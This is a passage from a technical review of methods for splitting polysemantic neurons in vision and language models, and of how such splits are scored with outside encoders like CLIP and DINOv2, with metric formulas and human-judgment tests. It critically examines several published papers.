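It is harder to say whether more agreement with CLIP makes one method better than another. DINOv2 scored slightly higher than PURE, though it was trained separately and has no information about the ResNet's weights. (Its input crops do depend on the neuron, because Dreyer and colleagues used the ResNet's attributions to make them.) If the score measured how well a split matches the network's own distinctions, DINOv2 would match them best of the three methods, even though it doesn't use the network's connections. Clustering by CLIP itself would presumably score higher still. Dreyer and colleagues call the DINOv2 clusters an ideal visual separation, and visual separation seems to be what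 the score measures.

The crops also complicate the comparison between contributions and activations. CLIP and DINOv2 were given only the region that mattered to the neuron, while the activations came from the full picture. Some of PURE's advantage over activations may therefore come from ignoring the background rather than from finding the correct circuit. Any method could ignore the background if it were given only the right region.

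Dreyer and colleagues list neurons for which activation clustering failed because many of the pictures came from one class, namely #143 (custard apples), #385 (shoji screens), #614 (lacewings) and #1055 (buckeyes). Clustering by contributions did not fix #614 and #1055, where the pictures from the dominant class still lay very close together.

They count these as failures because the clusters differ from CLIP's. Under the upstream criterion, whether they are failures depends on why the lacewing pictures are so close together. The lacewing pictures might excite the neuron through units that the other pictures do not use, in which case the split is correct, even if it looks odd. Or they might use the same units and simply vary less, because pictures of one species tend to resemble each other. K-means with two centres can then place one centre on the tight group and the other on everything else,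 although there is only one cause. The distance to CLIP's clusters cannot distinguish these cases, but one could check whether the two centres give weight to different units.

The score is least useful for neurons such as #271, where contributions and CLIP give different results and we most want to know which is right.

### Rewiring a channel

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, divide the neuron's incoming weights instead of its pictures, so that each part exists in the network as a channel. A virtual neuron is only a label for a group of pictures, so the standard method cannot, for instance, generate an image that excites it.

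They begin with the class labels. A channel is a candidate if it contributes more than a set share of the score for each of two classes, on a sufficient fraction of those classes' pictures. A candidate may not be polysemantic, since two breeds of dog might share a channel that detects something common to both. To check, they average the contributions of the preceding layer's channels over all training pictures of each class, which gives one "average relevance vector" per class. If the cosine between the two vectors is below 0.5, they call the channel polysemantic for those classes.

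A simple case gives a sense of what this number means. Suppose that one shared unit contributes an amount $s$ for both classes and that a unit specific to each class contributes $t$. The vectors are then $(s,t,0)$ and $(s,0,t)$, and their cosine is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}.$$

It equals 0.5 when the shared unit supplies exactly half of the activation. Real channels have many inputs, so the relation is less exact, but the test roughly checks whether the two classes excite the channel mostly through different units.

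Channel #1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 is relevant for digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its cosine is 0.47. Clocks and cauliflowers have no obvious common meaning, yet the channel only narrowly passes the test. In the simple case above, a cosine of 0.47 would mean that one shared unit supplied almost half of the activation for both. Contributions can overlap substantially even when the meanings are unrelated, as one would expect if the preceding layer is also in superposition.

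The network supplies the vectors, but the choice of 0.5, which sets how different two vectors must be, also rests partly on how people classify things. Hesse and colleagues say they chose settings that gave reasonable results and agreed with earlier knowledge, and they mention the relation between their cosine and similarity in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

To split the channel, they sort its inputs. Some matter mainly for clocks, some mainly for cauliflowers, and the rest are neutral. A new clock channel keeps the weights on the clock and neutral inputs, and a new cauliflower channel keeps those on the cauliflower and neutral inputs. Adding the two together counts the neutral inputs twice, so a residual channel that has only the neutral inputs is subtracted:

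$$(\text{clock}+\text{neutral})+(\text{cauliflower}+\text{neutral})-\text{neutral}=\text{original}.$$

The rest of the network therefore receives the same signal as before.

For every channel in the layer that met their definition, Hesse and colleagues built the new channels from ImageNet's training pictures and tested them on its validation pictures. Each activation in the table is a percentage of the original channel's activation on the same kind of picture.

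| Pictures | Channel for class 1 | Channel for class 2 | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 114 | −9 | 0 |
| Class 2 | −21 | 125 | 0 |

Each new channel responds to its own class about as strongly as the original did, and the other class slightly lowers its activation. This is partly by construction, because Hesse and colleagues removed from each channel the inputs that matter most for the other class. But removing those inputs did not guarantee that so little response to the other class would remain, or that the pattern would carry over to new pictures. The result shows that the upstream difference between the two classes is a stable property of the network and not an accident of 100 selected photographs.

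The empty residual channel is weaker evidence, because how empty it is depends partly on a setting between 0 and 1, as well as on how cleanly the channel's causes separate. The setting controls how much more an input has to matter for one class than for the other to be assigned to that class. At 1, almost any difference is enough, so almost no inputs are left over.

Hesse and colleagues also generated artificial images that strongly excite the new channels. The two concepts looked more isolated than in the original channel's image, but faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock channel's image. The researchers suggest that the two channels still share inputs that matter for both.

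Because the method relies on class labels, it cannot separate two meanings that occur in the same class, and it gives no information about a feature with no class of its own. It would also split a detector with one meaning if two classes activated it through separate pathways, as left-facing and right-facing dog heads do in InceptionV1. Conversely, it would fail to split a channel with two meanings if both classes contained the same mixture of them, because the classes' average vectors would be similar.

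### Parts that add up to the neuron

Three of the same four researchers later helped develop a version that needs no labels. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) divides a neuron's incoming weights among any number of subunits whose outputs sum to the original activation.

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on neurons in DINOv2, the model that Dreyer and colleagues used as an outside reference. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and computes a vector for each, so DUNE works on single patches. Bağcı and colleagues kept two random patch vectors from each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training pictures. For each neuron, they then took the 400,000 patches that activated it most, or about one in six. This sample includes much weaker responses than the 100 pictures used by the earlier methods.

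For each patch, DUNE multiplies each activation in the preceding layer by the neuron's corresponding weight, which gives the contribution vector. It scales these vectors to length 1, so that only the relative contributions matter and not their overall strength, and clusters them with HDBSCAN. HDBSCAN finds dense groups of points, leaves out scattered ones, and does not need the number of clusters in advance. DUNE then represents each cluster by the average of its vectors, weighted by how confidently each vector belongs to the cluster.

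The final step divides each input's weight among the subunits, with the shares adding up to the original weight. If an input matters clearly more for one cluster than for the others, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. If it matters clearly more for several clusters, their subunits share the weight equally, and if no group stands out, all the subunits share it equally. For each neuron, DUNE tries twenty thresholds for how large the difference must be and picks the one at which the subunits respond most selectively to their own clusters.

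The invented neuron from the worked example shows how this method differs from PURE. Its weights on the triangle, fur, vanes and text units are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1. If the clustering groups the ear with the windmill and leaves the sign by itself, one subunit receives the weights (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0) and the other (0, 0, 0, 1). Suppose the network sees a triangular road sign with writing on it, with upstream activations (4, 0, 0, 4.4). The neuron outputs 8.4, with 4 from the first subunit and 4.4 from the second. PURE would have to assign the whole picture to one part, and because the sign's centre is slightly nearer, the description would omit the triangle. When several causes act at once, dividing the weights represents the neuron better than dividing the pictures.

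Bağcı and colleagues emphasise that the split leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Classification accuracy was 84.29 percent with the subunits and 84.3 percent without, while sparse autoencoders and other methods that only approximate the layer lost up to seven points. This matters to anyone who wants to use the split network, but it isn't evidence that the split is correct, because any division of the weights that adds up to the original, even a random one, would preserve accuracy just as exactly. Bağcı and colleagues use "perfect faithfulness" to mean that the parts together reproduce the neuron. This is a much weaker requirement than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which is that an explanation reflect how the model reasons.

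HDBSCAN infers the number of parts from the data, but the result also depends on two choices by the researcher, the number of patches supplied and the minimum cluster size. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings until the layer's 768 neurons had about eight subunits each on average, to match the size of the autoencoders in the comparison. With 60,000 patches per neuron, the average was about four, and the algorithm split 673 of the 768 neurons. By default, a cluster needed at least 1,000 patches, so a meaning that appeared in fewer could not have its own subunit.

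With fixed settings, the clusters seem fairly stable. Across three runs on the same data, the subunits were about 92 percent similar on average, compared with 87 percent for the most stable autoencoder and 13 percent for the simplest one. A method that finds distinctions already present in the network should give repeatable results, although a method can also repeat the same mistake.

### Scoring a split in the space that produced it

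The main evidence that DUNE's subunits are less polysemantic than the original neurons is a coherence score, which rose from 36.2 for the neurons to 64.85 for the subunits. To compute it, Bağcı and colleagues took the 100 validation pictures that excited each unit most. In each picture they found the position where the unit responded most strongly, took the layer's activation vector there, and scaled it to length 1. If $e_i$ is this vector for picture $i$ and $w_i$ a weight that grows with the unit's activation, the score is

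$$C=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}w_iw_j\,e_i\cdot e_j}{\sum_{i\ne j}w_iw_j},$$

the weighted average cosine between pairs of pictures, reported as a percentage.

The vectors $e_i$ come from the network before the split, in the layer that contains the neurons. Bağcı and colleagues chose them over vectors from an outside model so that the score would measure only how well one can separate concepts the network already encodes, without relying on another model's measure of similarity. But this choice gives an advantage to methods that build their units in the same space.

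They demonstrated the advantage themselves in an experiment that clustered the layer's activations, much as O'Mahony and colleagues had done, and turned each cluster centre into a unit that responds to vectors pointing in its direction. The score measures whether the pictures that activate a unit most have activation vectors that point the same way, which is true of these units by construction. In addition, they showed three vision-language models, which process images and text together, the nine top pictures of two units side by side. Each model chose the more coherent set, and the majority decided.

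| Vectors clustered | Algorithm | Coherence score | Rank by the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (weights split at random) | None | 35.71 | 4 |
| Layer activations | HDBSCAN | 80.08 | 3 |
| Layer activations | k-means | 78.57 | 5 |
| Contributions | k-means | 52.67 | 2 |
| Contributions (DUNE) | HDBSCAN | 64.85 | 1 |

The units built from activations have by far the highest coherence scores, which Bağcı and colleagues say is expected because the score uses the same space. But the vision-language models ranked these units below both versions built from contributions, and ranked one of them below even the random split, though its score was more than twice as high. Across the five rows, the rank correlation between the coherence score and the models' ranking is −0.1, so here the score essentially doesn't predict which pictures look coherent.

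The random-split control has as many subunits as the other versions but scores no better than the original neurons, so DUNE's improvement does not come merely from having more units. The contributions must contain information about which inputs belong together.

DUNE clusters contributions from the preceding layer, so its score is not circular in the same direct way. The contributions are still closely related to the activations in which the score measures similarity, because the layer computes those activations from the same inputs that make up the contributions. Patches with nearly identical inputs will therefore have similar vectors in both spaces. This is less of a problem for the comparison with autoencoders, since most of them learn their features from those same activations, which should, if anything, favour them over DUNE.

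In the main comparison, which covers twelve sets of units including the original neurons, rankings by the coherence score and by the vision-language models agree much better, with a correlation of about 0.76 calculated from the published ranks. The clearest exceptions are two older statistical methods that describe each activation vector as a combination of learned directions. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, in which the amounts of each direction cannot be negative, ranked first by the vision-language models and fifth on coherence. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, ranked fifth by the models and tenth on coherence. On a second network, a vision transformer trained on labelled pictures, the correlation was about 0.90, and DUNE ranked first on both measures.

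Bağcı and colleagues also compared DUNE with the four strongest autoencoders in eight other settings, with different layers, network sizes, network families and numbers of units. DUNE had the highest coherence score in all eight. The vision-language models ranked it first in four, second in one, third in one and fourth in two.

The two measures differ in ways that may explain some of the disagreement. The coherence score covers 100 pictures and compares only the position where the unit responds most, while the models were given nine whole pictures. The models were also told to accept any shared property, including colour, texture and shape, whereas the score depends on every property the layer encodes. A unit that responded to triangles in dogs and windmills could satisfy the instructions and still have a low coherence score, because the layer encodes much else about dogs and windmills. On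 neuron #271, a score based on the network's own activations might well be wrong in the same way as CLIP.

Neither measure penalises a split for being too fine, because each depends only on how alike a single unit's pictures are. Splitting a dog-head detector into left-facing and right-facing heads would probably raise its coherence, although most people would say the detector had one meaning. The rise from 36.2 to 64.85 therefore shows that the subunits are more uniform than the neurons, but not that each neuron had eight meanings.

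Vision-language models should not be the only judges of units, because units can look coherent while leaving out much of what the network computes. When these models did the judging, units from matrix factorisation won 78 percent of their comparisons, against 67 percent for DUNE's. But the matrix factorisation units reproduced only 57 percent of the variation in the layer's activations, and accuracy fell from 84.3 to 78.3 percent when they replaced the layer.

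Bağcı and colleagues add a measure that isn't limited to the strongest responses. They give each unit a one-concept description and test how well the concept's estimated presence in new pictures predicts the unit's activation. The correlation was about 10 percent for the original neurons, 13 percent for the random split and 34 percent for DUNE. This supports the claim that the subunits have describable meanings better than coherence does, though it relies on outside models to estimate which concepts a picture contains.

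### The same vectors in language models

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, arrived at the same vector for language models. A "neuron embedding" is a neuron's input multiplied entry by entry by the neuron's weights, which is DUNE's contribution vector before scaling. Foote uses it because a vector that the model itself computes is less likely to introduce structure that the model does not use, which is also the reason for the upstream criterion.

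Foote applied the method to GPT2-small, an early language model from OpenAI. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 passages that produced at least 75 percent of its maximum activation and merged them into clusters by cosine distance. One neuron had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another had two meanings, one almost 50 times as common as the other. Someone who read only a few of its passages would probably have thought it was monosemantic.

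Foote compared neuron embeddings with the unweighted inputs to show that the weights help. With the weights, the typical distance within clusters fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. But he measured each set of clusters in its own space, so the figures are not on the same scale. In the extreme case, if one kept only a single entry of each vector, the cosine between two passages would be 1 or −1, and the clusters would be perfectly tight and far apart whatever the passages were about.

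Foote also trained a sparse autoencoder to keep these distances small, on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The average distance between the inputs that excite a feature fell from 0.21 to 0.08, as expected from the training. But the loss in the network's accuracy grew from 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points, and the share of features active on each input rose from 2.4 to 9.1 percent. Foote suggests only tentatively that the features became easier to interpret, and notes that the network is a toy.

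Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on language models with measures that do not use DUNE's own vectors, and the results were mixed. In one test, a language model was given five passages, four of which excited the same unit, and had to pick out the other one. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. For one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, the success rate was 20.3 percent for the original neurons and 20.8 percent for DUNE's subunits. When the test used only passages that produced more than 75 percent of a unit's maximum activation, the rate for DUNE rose to 38.3 percent. The subunits' strongest responses had a recognisable theme more often than their weaker ones, which make up most of a neuron's activity.

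## Evidence from outside models: scoring a split by image similarity

Scoring a split with an outside embedding model, as PURE's evaluation did with CLIP, avoids measuring the split in the space that produced it. Researchers have since proposed several general scores that also compare pictures in an outside model. These scores differ in which pictures they compare and how they allow for chance, and both choices affect the results more than one might expect.

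### Clarity and polysemanticity

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for searching a network, for example to find neurons that respond to watermarks. SemanticLens embeds each neuron's top-activating pictures with a model such as CLIP and represents the neuron by the average of those embeddings. It also includes two scores for how easily a person could interpret the neuron.

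The first, clarity, is the average cosine between all pairs of pictures in the top-activating set, cropped to the region that matters to the neuron. If there are $n$ pictures, each embedding has length 1, and $\bar v$ is their average, then

$$\text{clarity}=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\lVert\bar v\rVert^2-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

Clarity is therefore high when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction, because only then is their average long.

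Dreyer, Berend and colleagues compute their second score, polysemanticity, by dividing a neuron's top pictures into two clusters, adding up the embeddings in each, and subtracting the cosine between the two sums from 1. This score can distinguish neurons that have the same clarity. Suppose one neuron has 30 top pictures in two groups of 15, and the cosine between two pictures is 0.8 within a group and 0.4 across groups. Another neuron's 30 pictures form one loose group, in which every pair has a cosine of 0.59. Both neurons have a clarity of 0.59. But if the clustering divides each neuron's pictures into two clusters of 15, the polysemanticity score is 0.51 for the first neuron and 0.04 for the second.

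Both scores depend on which images the outside model separates. CLIP puts neuron #271's images of dogs and windmills far apart, so the neuron would probably have low clarity and high polysemanticity even if it detects only triangles. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that clarity is low for very abstract concepts, whose pictures look unrelated at first glance. Low clarity for #271 would correctly reflect that the common theme is hard to see quickly, but it would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the neuron has several meanings.

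Their comparison of two ResNet-50 networks contains a similar case. The less-trained network has a mop-like feature, which it uses to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, corded coat. The more-trained network has a feature specific to the Komondor. They also report that the second network's neurons are clearer overall. Some of that improvement may come from features following the object classes more closely, rather than from neurons having fewer meanings. A mop-like texture is one property, but an outside model will usually place pictures of mops and dogs further apart than pictures of one breed.

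### Weighting every picture by its activation

The top-activating set leaves out a neuron's weaker responses. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, therefore compare all pictures in a large collection. They rescale a unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $a_i$ is the rescaled activation for picture $i$ and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between two pictures in an outside model, usually DINOv2, the MonoSemanticity score is

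$$MS=\frac{\sum_{i<j}a_ia_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}a_ia_j}.$$

This is a weighted average like DUNE's coherence score, but it uses outside embeddings and has no cut-off at 100 pictures. The formula in an earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) divides by the number of pairs instead of by their total weight. Under that formula, a unit that responds to one picture in a hundred could not score above about 0.0001. The main table of CLIP scores is the same in both versions and includes values of 1.00, so the researchers presumably used the weighted average in both.

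Pach and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five layers of CLIP and compared their units with CLIP's own neurons. The best neuron in each layer scored 0.01. When an SAE had as many units as the layer had neurons, its best unit scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. With 64 times as many units, the best unit scored 1.00 in every case.

The best score is a weak basis for comparing SAEs of different sizes, since a larger SAE has more chances to produce an extreme value. But in the last layer, about 90 percent of all units in the equal-sized SAE, not just the best ones, scored higher than the original neurons. Scores rose overall until the SAE had four times as many units as the layer had neurons, and then fell. Allowing fewer active features per picture also raised the scores, but the SAE then reproduced the layer's activations less accurately.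 With one active feature, it reproduced 31 percent of the variation in those activations, compared with 75 percent with fifty.

Much of the gap between 0.01 and the SAE scores probably comes from how the formula treats weak responses. SAE units output exactly zero for most pictures. The CLIP neurons in this comparison can have negative activations as well as positive ones, so after rescaling, an ordinary picture has an activation well above 0. Suppose one picture in a hundred shows a koala, koala pictures have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and all other pairs have a cosine of 0. A unit with an activation of 1 for koalas and 0 for everything else scores 0.9. If its activation for everything else is 0.5, pairs of koalas make up only 0.04 percent of the total weight, and the score falls to about 0.0004, even though the top-activating pictures are still all koalas.

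Polysemanticity concerns strong responses to unrelated things. A neuron that is half active for everything has a different problem, though it seems fair to say that it is not a koala detector. Pach and colleagues do show an original neuron that responds strongly to both cellphones and rulers, but a score of 0.01 does not establish that the other neurons are like it.

A score that rounds to 1.00 requires pictures that DINOv2 encodes almost identically, so the units that reach it probably respond to near-duplicates. Like DUNE's coherence score, this score does not penalise units for being too narrow.

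### An index with three parts

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) wanted a score that would be high only if a neuron's clusters were separate, matched known classes and had clear names. They studied the last two stages of a ResNet-50 (layer3 and layer4). For each channel, they found the 50 image patches that activated it most, embedded them with CLIP, and computed three quantities.

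- Separation ($S$) measures how far apart the clusters are. Gupta and Kumar run k-means with two to five clusters and keep the division with the best average silhouette. If a patch has an average distance $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$.
- Class alignment ($Q$) is the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the pictures' class labels. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they match perfectly.
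- Distinctness ($D$) uses CLIP's text encoder. For each cluster, Gupta and Kumar compare the average embedding with 1,602 short texts and subtract the second-highest similarity from the highest. They then average over the clusters.

All three could be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compare each with 20 randomised versions. If the real value is $z$ standard deviations above their average, the calibrated value is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three calibrated values. A channel at chance level has 0.5 for each, and 0.125 overall.

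To randomise $S$, they apply a random rotation $R$ to all of a channel's embeddings. But rotation leaves every distance unchanged:

$$\lVert Rv_i-Rv_j\rVert=\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert.$$

The silhouette depends only on distances, so it is the same before and after. Only the random starting points of k-means could make it vary. The calibrated value of $S$ should therefore be about 0.5 for every channel, however many meanings the channel has, so the test cannot detect clusters.

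The reported results are very different. Gupta and Kumar measure how well each quantity separates real channels from randomised ones by the AUROC, the probability that a random real channel scores higher than a random null one, which is 0.5 for a useless measure. For $S$ alone they report 1.000 in layer4 and 0.960 in layer3. They explain the near-perfect value by saying that rotation destroys the geometric structure, but rotation preserves it, so these values cannot come from the test as described. Perhaps the code rotated each embedding separately, scattering them in random directions. The test would then be very easy to pass, because almost any set of real pictures has more structure than random directions. Gupta and Kumar also note that $S$ could be high for a channel whose patches differ only in lighting.

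A more informative null would be a single cloud of random points with the same average and spread in each direction as the channel's embeddings. One could then test whether the real embeddings cluster more clearly than these random points.

The doubt about $S$ also applies to the whole index. Gupta and Kumar's table gives the index an AUROC of 0.987 in layer4, but their text gives 0.599. Shuffling the cluster assignments to randomise $Q$ tests whether clusters and classes are related, but a channel that responds to two breeds of dog could easily pass this test.

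The formula for $D$ has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't compare clusters with each other, so two clusters that both match "dog" can each contribute a high value. Second, the 1,602 texts are 267 names and concepts, each phrased six ways. Unless the code merges the phrasings, the two best matches for a cluster of dogs may be two ways of writing "dog", and the difference between their scores will be tiny even though the cluster's meaning is clear.

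$D$ also depends heavily on the text encoder. When Gupta and Kumar recomputed it for 200 neurons with a different CLIP text encoder, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was about 0.21 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). They conclude that distinctness is relative to the concepts of the language model used to measure it. The ranking by the full index also varies considerably with the number of patches. Rankings from 10 and 40 patches had correlations of about 0.21 and 0.42 with the ranking from 50.

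Gupta and Kumar find much higher index values in layer4 than in layer3 and infer that polysemanticity increases with depth. Part of this difference may come from the index itself. Layer4 is closer to the class scores, so its channels follow object classes more closely, and $Q$ rises when clusters match classes. The top-scoring layer3 channels respond to textures and patterns such as fur and latticework, which occur in many classes. A layer3 channel that mixed two textures would be polysemantic, but its clusters might match no class, which would give it a low index.

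### The same features in different encoders

Changing the outside model should make little difference if image similarity measures a property of the neuron. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, tested this with CLIP, BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They embedded images from Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and found that the average cosine similarity between pairs was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. A high average means that the embeddings point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy.

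They then computed MonoSemanticity scores for SAEs trained on CLIP, BLIP2 and DINOv3, using each of the three models in turn as the outside encoder. Whichever model an SAE was trained on, its scores were highest with CLIP as the encoder, lower with BLIP2 and lowest with DINOv3. Each SAE's features were the same under all three encoders, so these differences came from the encoder.

The score is an average of cosines, so a unit that responded to pictures at random would score about 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3. Reporting $(MS-c)/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the encoder's average cosine, could correct for this. Raw scores of 0.76 in CLIP and 0.535 in DINOv3 would then both become 0.5. Crowding lowers SemanticLens's polysemanticity score instead of raising it. Two unrelated groups of 15 pictures, each with an internal cosine of 0.8, would score 0.36 if the cosine between them were CLIP's average,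 and 0.91 if it were DINOv3's.

This correction would not change the order of units within one encoder, so crowding by itself does not show that CLIP's ranking is wrong. The correction also matters less for Pach and colleagues' main results, because DINOv2 seems to have a baseline near zero, judging by the score of 0.01 for neurons that are partly active on nearly every picture.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that uses no outside model. They describe each picture by the set of SAE features active on it, counting a feature as active if its activation exceeds its average in training. If two pictures have the sets $A$ and $B$, their similarity is

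$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cap B|+|A\setminus B|+|B\setminus A|},$$

the number of shared features divided by the number present in either picture. A feature's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of pictures on which it is active. The general formula, which can weight the two kinds of unshared feature differently, comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, so Filus and Pokuciński call the result the Tversky Monosemanticity Score. "Overlap score" is a plainer name.

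Two features of a DINOv3 SAE show how the overlap score can help. The first feature's images mixed islands with musical instruments, and the second's mixed animals, textures, boats and food. The MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3 for both and slightly higher for the second, even though the second looks more mixed. The overlap score was lower for the second, at 0.05 compared with 0.12 for the first.

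The score is based on the idea that a feature for bird wings will usually be active together with features for beaks and feathers. This is evidence of a shared context, which is not the same as a single concept. Suppose a feature detects wings of any kind. Two bird pictures might share features for wings, beak and feathers and have one other feature each, giving an overlap of 3/5. A bird and an aeroplane might share only the wing feature and have three others each, giving 1/7. The score would penalise the feature for appearing in two settings, although it has one meaning. A feature that responded to two different things that always appear together would score well. On #271, dogs and windmills would probably have few other features in common, so this score could fail just as CLIP's does.

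Filus and Pokuciński say that their score suits natural images, where concepts tend to appear in consistent contexts. To guard against misleading cases, they suggest checking the variance of a feature's pictures in the original model's embedding.

### How far the two scores agree

Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each model, varying the type, the number of units and the number of active features. Within each SAE, they correlated the overlap score with the MonoSemanticity score, using the original model as the encoder. For DINOv3, the correlation was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs. For CLIP, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

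They attribute the disagreement on CLIP to its anisotropy, but that can't be the whole explanation, since all 18 SAEs used the same CLIP model as their encoder. The number of active features also matters. The correlations for CLIP were between 0.22 and 0.54 with 10 active features per picture, and between 0.78 and 0.90 with 64. The SAEs with 10 active features also reproduced CLIP's activations less well, so their overlaps may describe the pictures poorly.

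The variance check supports the same conclusion. If all embeddings have length 1, their variance is $1-\lVert\bar v\rVert^2$, which is almost exactly 1 minus the clarity score defined earlier. So a feature with low variance in CLIP has pictures with a high average cosine in CLIP. For one common type of SAE with 32 active features, overlap had a correlation of −0.90 with variance on CLIP and between 0.70 and 0.77 with MonoSemanticity. If Filus and Pokuciński normalised the embeddings, both comparisons used the same CLIP cosines, and the weaker correlation with MonoSemanticity must come from the weighting by activation or the choice of pictures.

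Two scores can agree and both be wrong, so Filus and Pokuciński also ran a deletion test. For each SAE, they trained a linear classifier to predict the 100 classes from the SAE's features. They then set the features with the largest weights for a class to zero and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. For each model, over its 18 SAEs, they correlated this drop with the SAE's average score.

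| Model | Features removed | Correlation with overlap score | Correlation with MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1 | 0.783 | 0.721 |
| CLIP | 4 | 0.864 | 0.653 |
| BLIP2 | 1 | 0.719 | 0.818 |
| BLIP2 | 4 | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| BLIP2 | 32 | 0.732 | 0.577 |
| DINOv3 | 1 | 0.837 | 0.878 |
| DINOv3 | 4 | 0.876 | 0.893 |

The overlap score predicted the drop better on CLIP, where the embeddings crowd together most. On DINOv3, the outside score did slightly better for every number of features removed. It also did better on BLIP2 when eight or fewer features were removed, although BLIP2's embeddings are far more anisotropic than DINOv3's.

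These differences are small for a sample of only 18 SAEs. A rough 95 percent interval around the correlation of 0.653 runs from 0.27 to 0.86, which nearly includes the 0.864 for the overlap score. SAEs with fewer active features also tended to have both higher overlap scores and larger drops, so the correlations could arise even if neither score picked out the right features within an SAE. The drop measures only how much the classifier relied on the deleted features for one class. Deleting a feature that stood for both apples and buses would lower accuracy on apples, as would deleting one that stood only for apples.

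### What CLIP overlooks

An encoder can also miss a difference that matters. In early 2024, *Eyes Wide Shut?* looked for such failures in pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7 percent correctly, so the differences were easy to see.

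With help from the language model GPT-4, they sorted the differences into nine kinds, including orientation, viewpoint, the number of objects and their relative position. They then tested how well ten CLIP-type models of various sizes could match pairs of pictures with the right descriptions. Larger models and more training data helped with two kinds of difference, colour and an object's state, but all the models still did poorly on the other seven. On orientation, the best model matched 27 percent of the pairs.

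The search selected extreme disagreements, so it does not show how often CLIP misses a difference. It also used DINOv2 as the standard and covered only models available at the time.

Because of these gaps, CLIP can undervalue a correct split as well as reward a wrong one. If the upstream criterion divided InceptionV1's dog-head detector into left-facing and right-facing heads, an encoder that barely registers orientation would find almost no difference between the parts. Many people would also keep the neuron whole, but the encoder would score the split low because it misses orientation, whether or not the parts differ in meaning. The same encoder would also find no difference if a neuron responded to single objects through one set of units and to crowds of them through another.

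### What a high score supports

A high clarity or MonoSemanticity score supports the claim that a unit's images share something the encoder represents strongly. With CLIP, this is often the type of object, so the score is useful for finding neurons that will be easy to label. Making this claim requires comparing the score with the encoder's baseline and, for MonoSemanticity, also considering how often the units are active. A high score for a split supports the narrower claim that the encoder distinguishes the parts.

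The network may not distinguish groups of images that an outside model separates, and it may not use a unit in the way the unit's pictures suggest. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues make a related point about neurons that look redundant. An outside model places the stripes of a zebra close to those of a striped boarfish, but a network that has to tell the animals apart may use them very differently. Pach and colleagues found a mismatch in the other direction. They attached an SAE to the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and increased the activation of single units. Increasing a unit whose pictures were all of golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention dogs of any kind. They suggest that LLaVA's language model may not represent breeds as finely as the image encoder does.

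A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The unit may have several meanings, it may have one meaning that the encoder does not represent strongly, or it may respond weakly to a wide range of pictures. Using several encoders would help rule out the quirks of any single encoder. It would probably not help with neuron #271, because any encoder that is good at recognising objects will separate dogs from windmills.

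## Evidence from people: which groups of images human judges find coherent

Researchers usually use scores based on outside embedding models in place of human judgment, and several studies have checked how well the two match by showing people the same pictures. In most of these studies, people judge whether a unit's pictures belong together. In a few, they instead predict which new pictures will excite the unit, and their answers are checked against the network's response.

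### Choosing the more uniform set

Pach and colleagues tested their MonoSemanticity score against human judgments of 1,000 pairs of units. The units came from CLIP, from SAEs trained on CLIP, and from an SAE trained on SigLIP, a similar model. For each pair, annotators saw the 16 ImageNet images that most activated each unit and answered the question "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The 71 annotators worked through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each pair went to three annotators, and the majority answer was used.

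With DINOv2 as the encoder, the majority of judges chose the unit with the higher score in 82.8 percent of cases, averaged with equal weight for each size of gap between the two scores. Agreement rose from 56.6 percent for nearly equal scores, little better than guessing, to 100 percent for the largest gaps.

An earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* also gives results for CLIP. Each column below sorts the pairs by the gap in that encoder's own scores.

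| Gap between the two scores | Agreement with people, DINOv2 | Agreement with people, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 56% | 55% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 66% | 81% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 71% | 93% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 81% | 96% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 85% | 93% |

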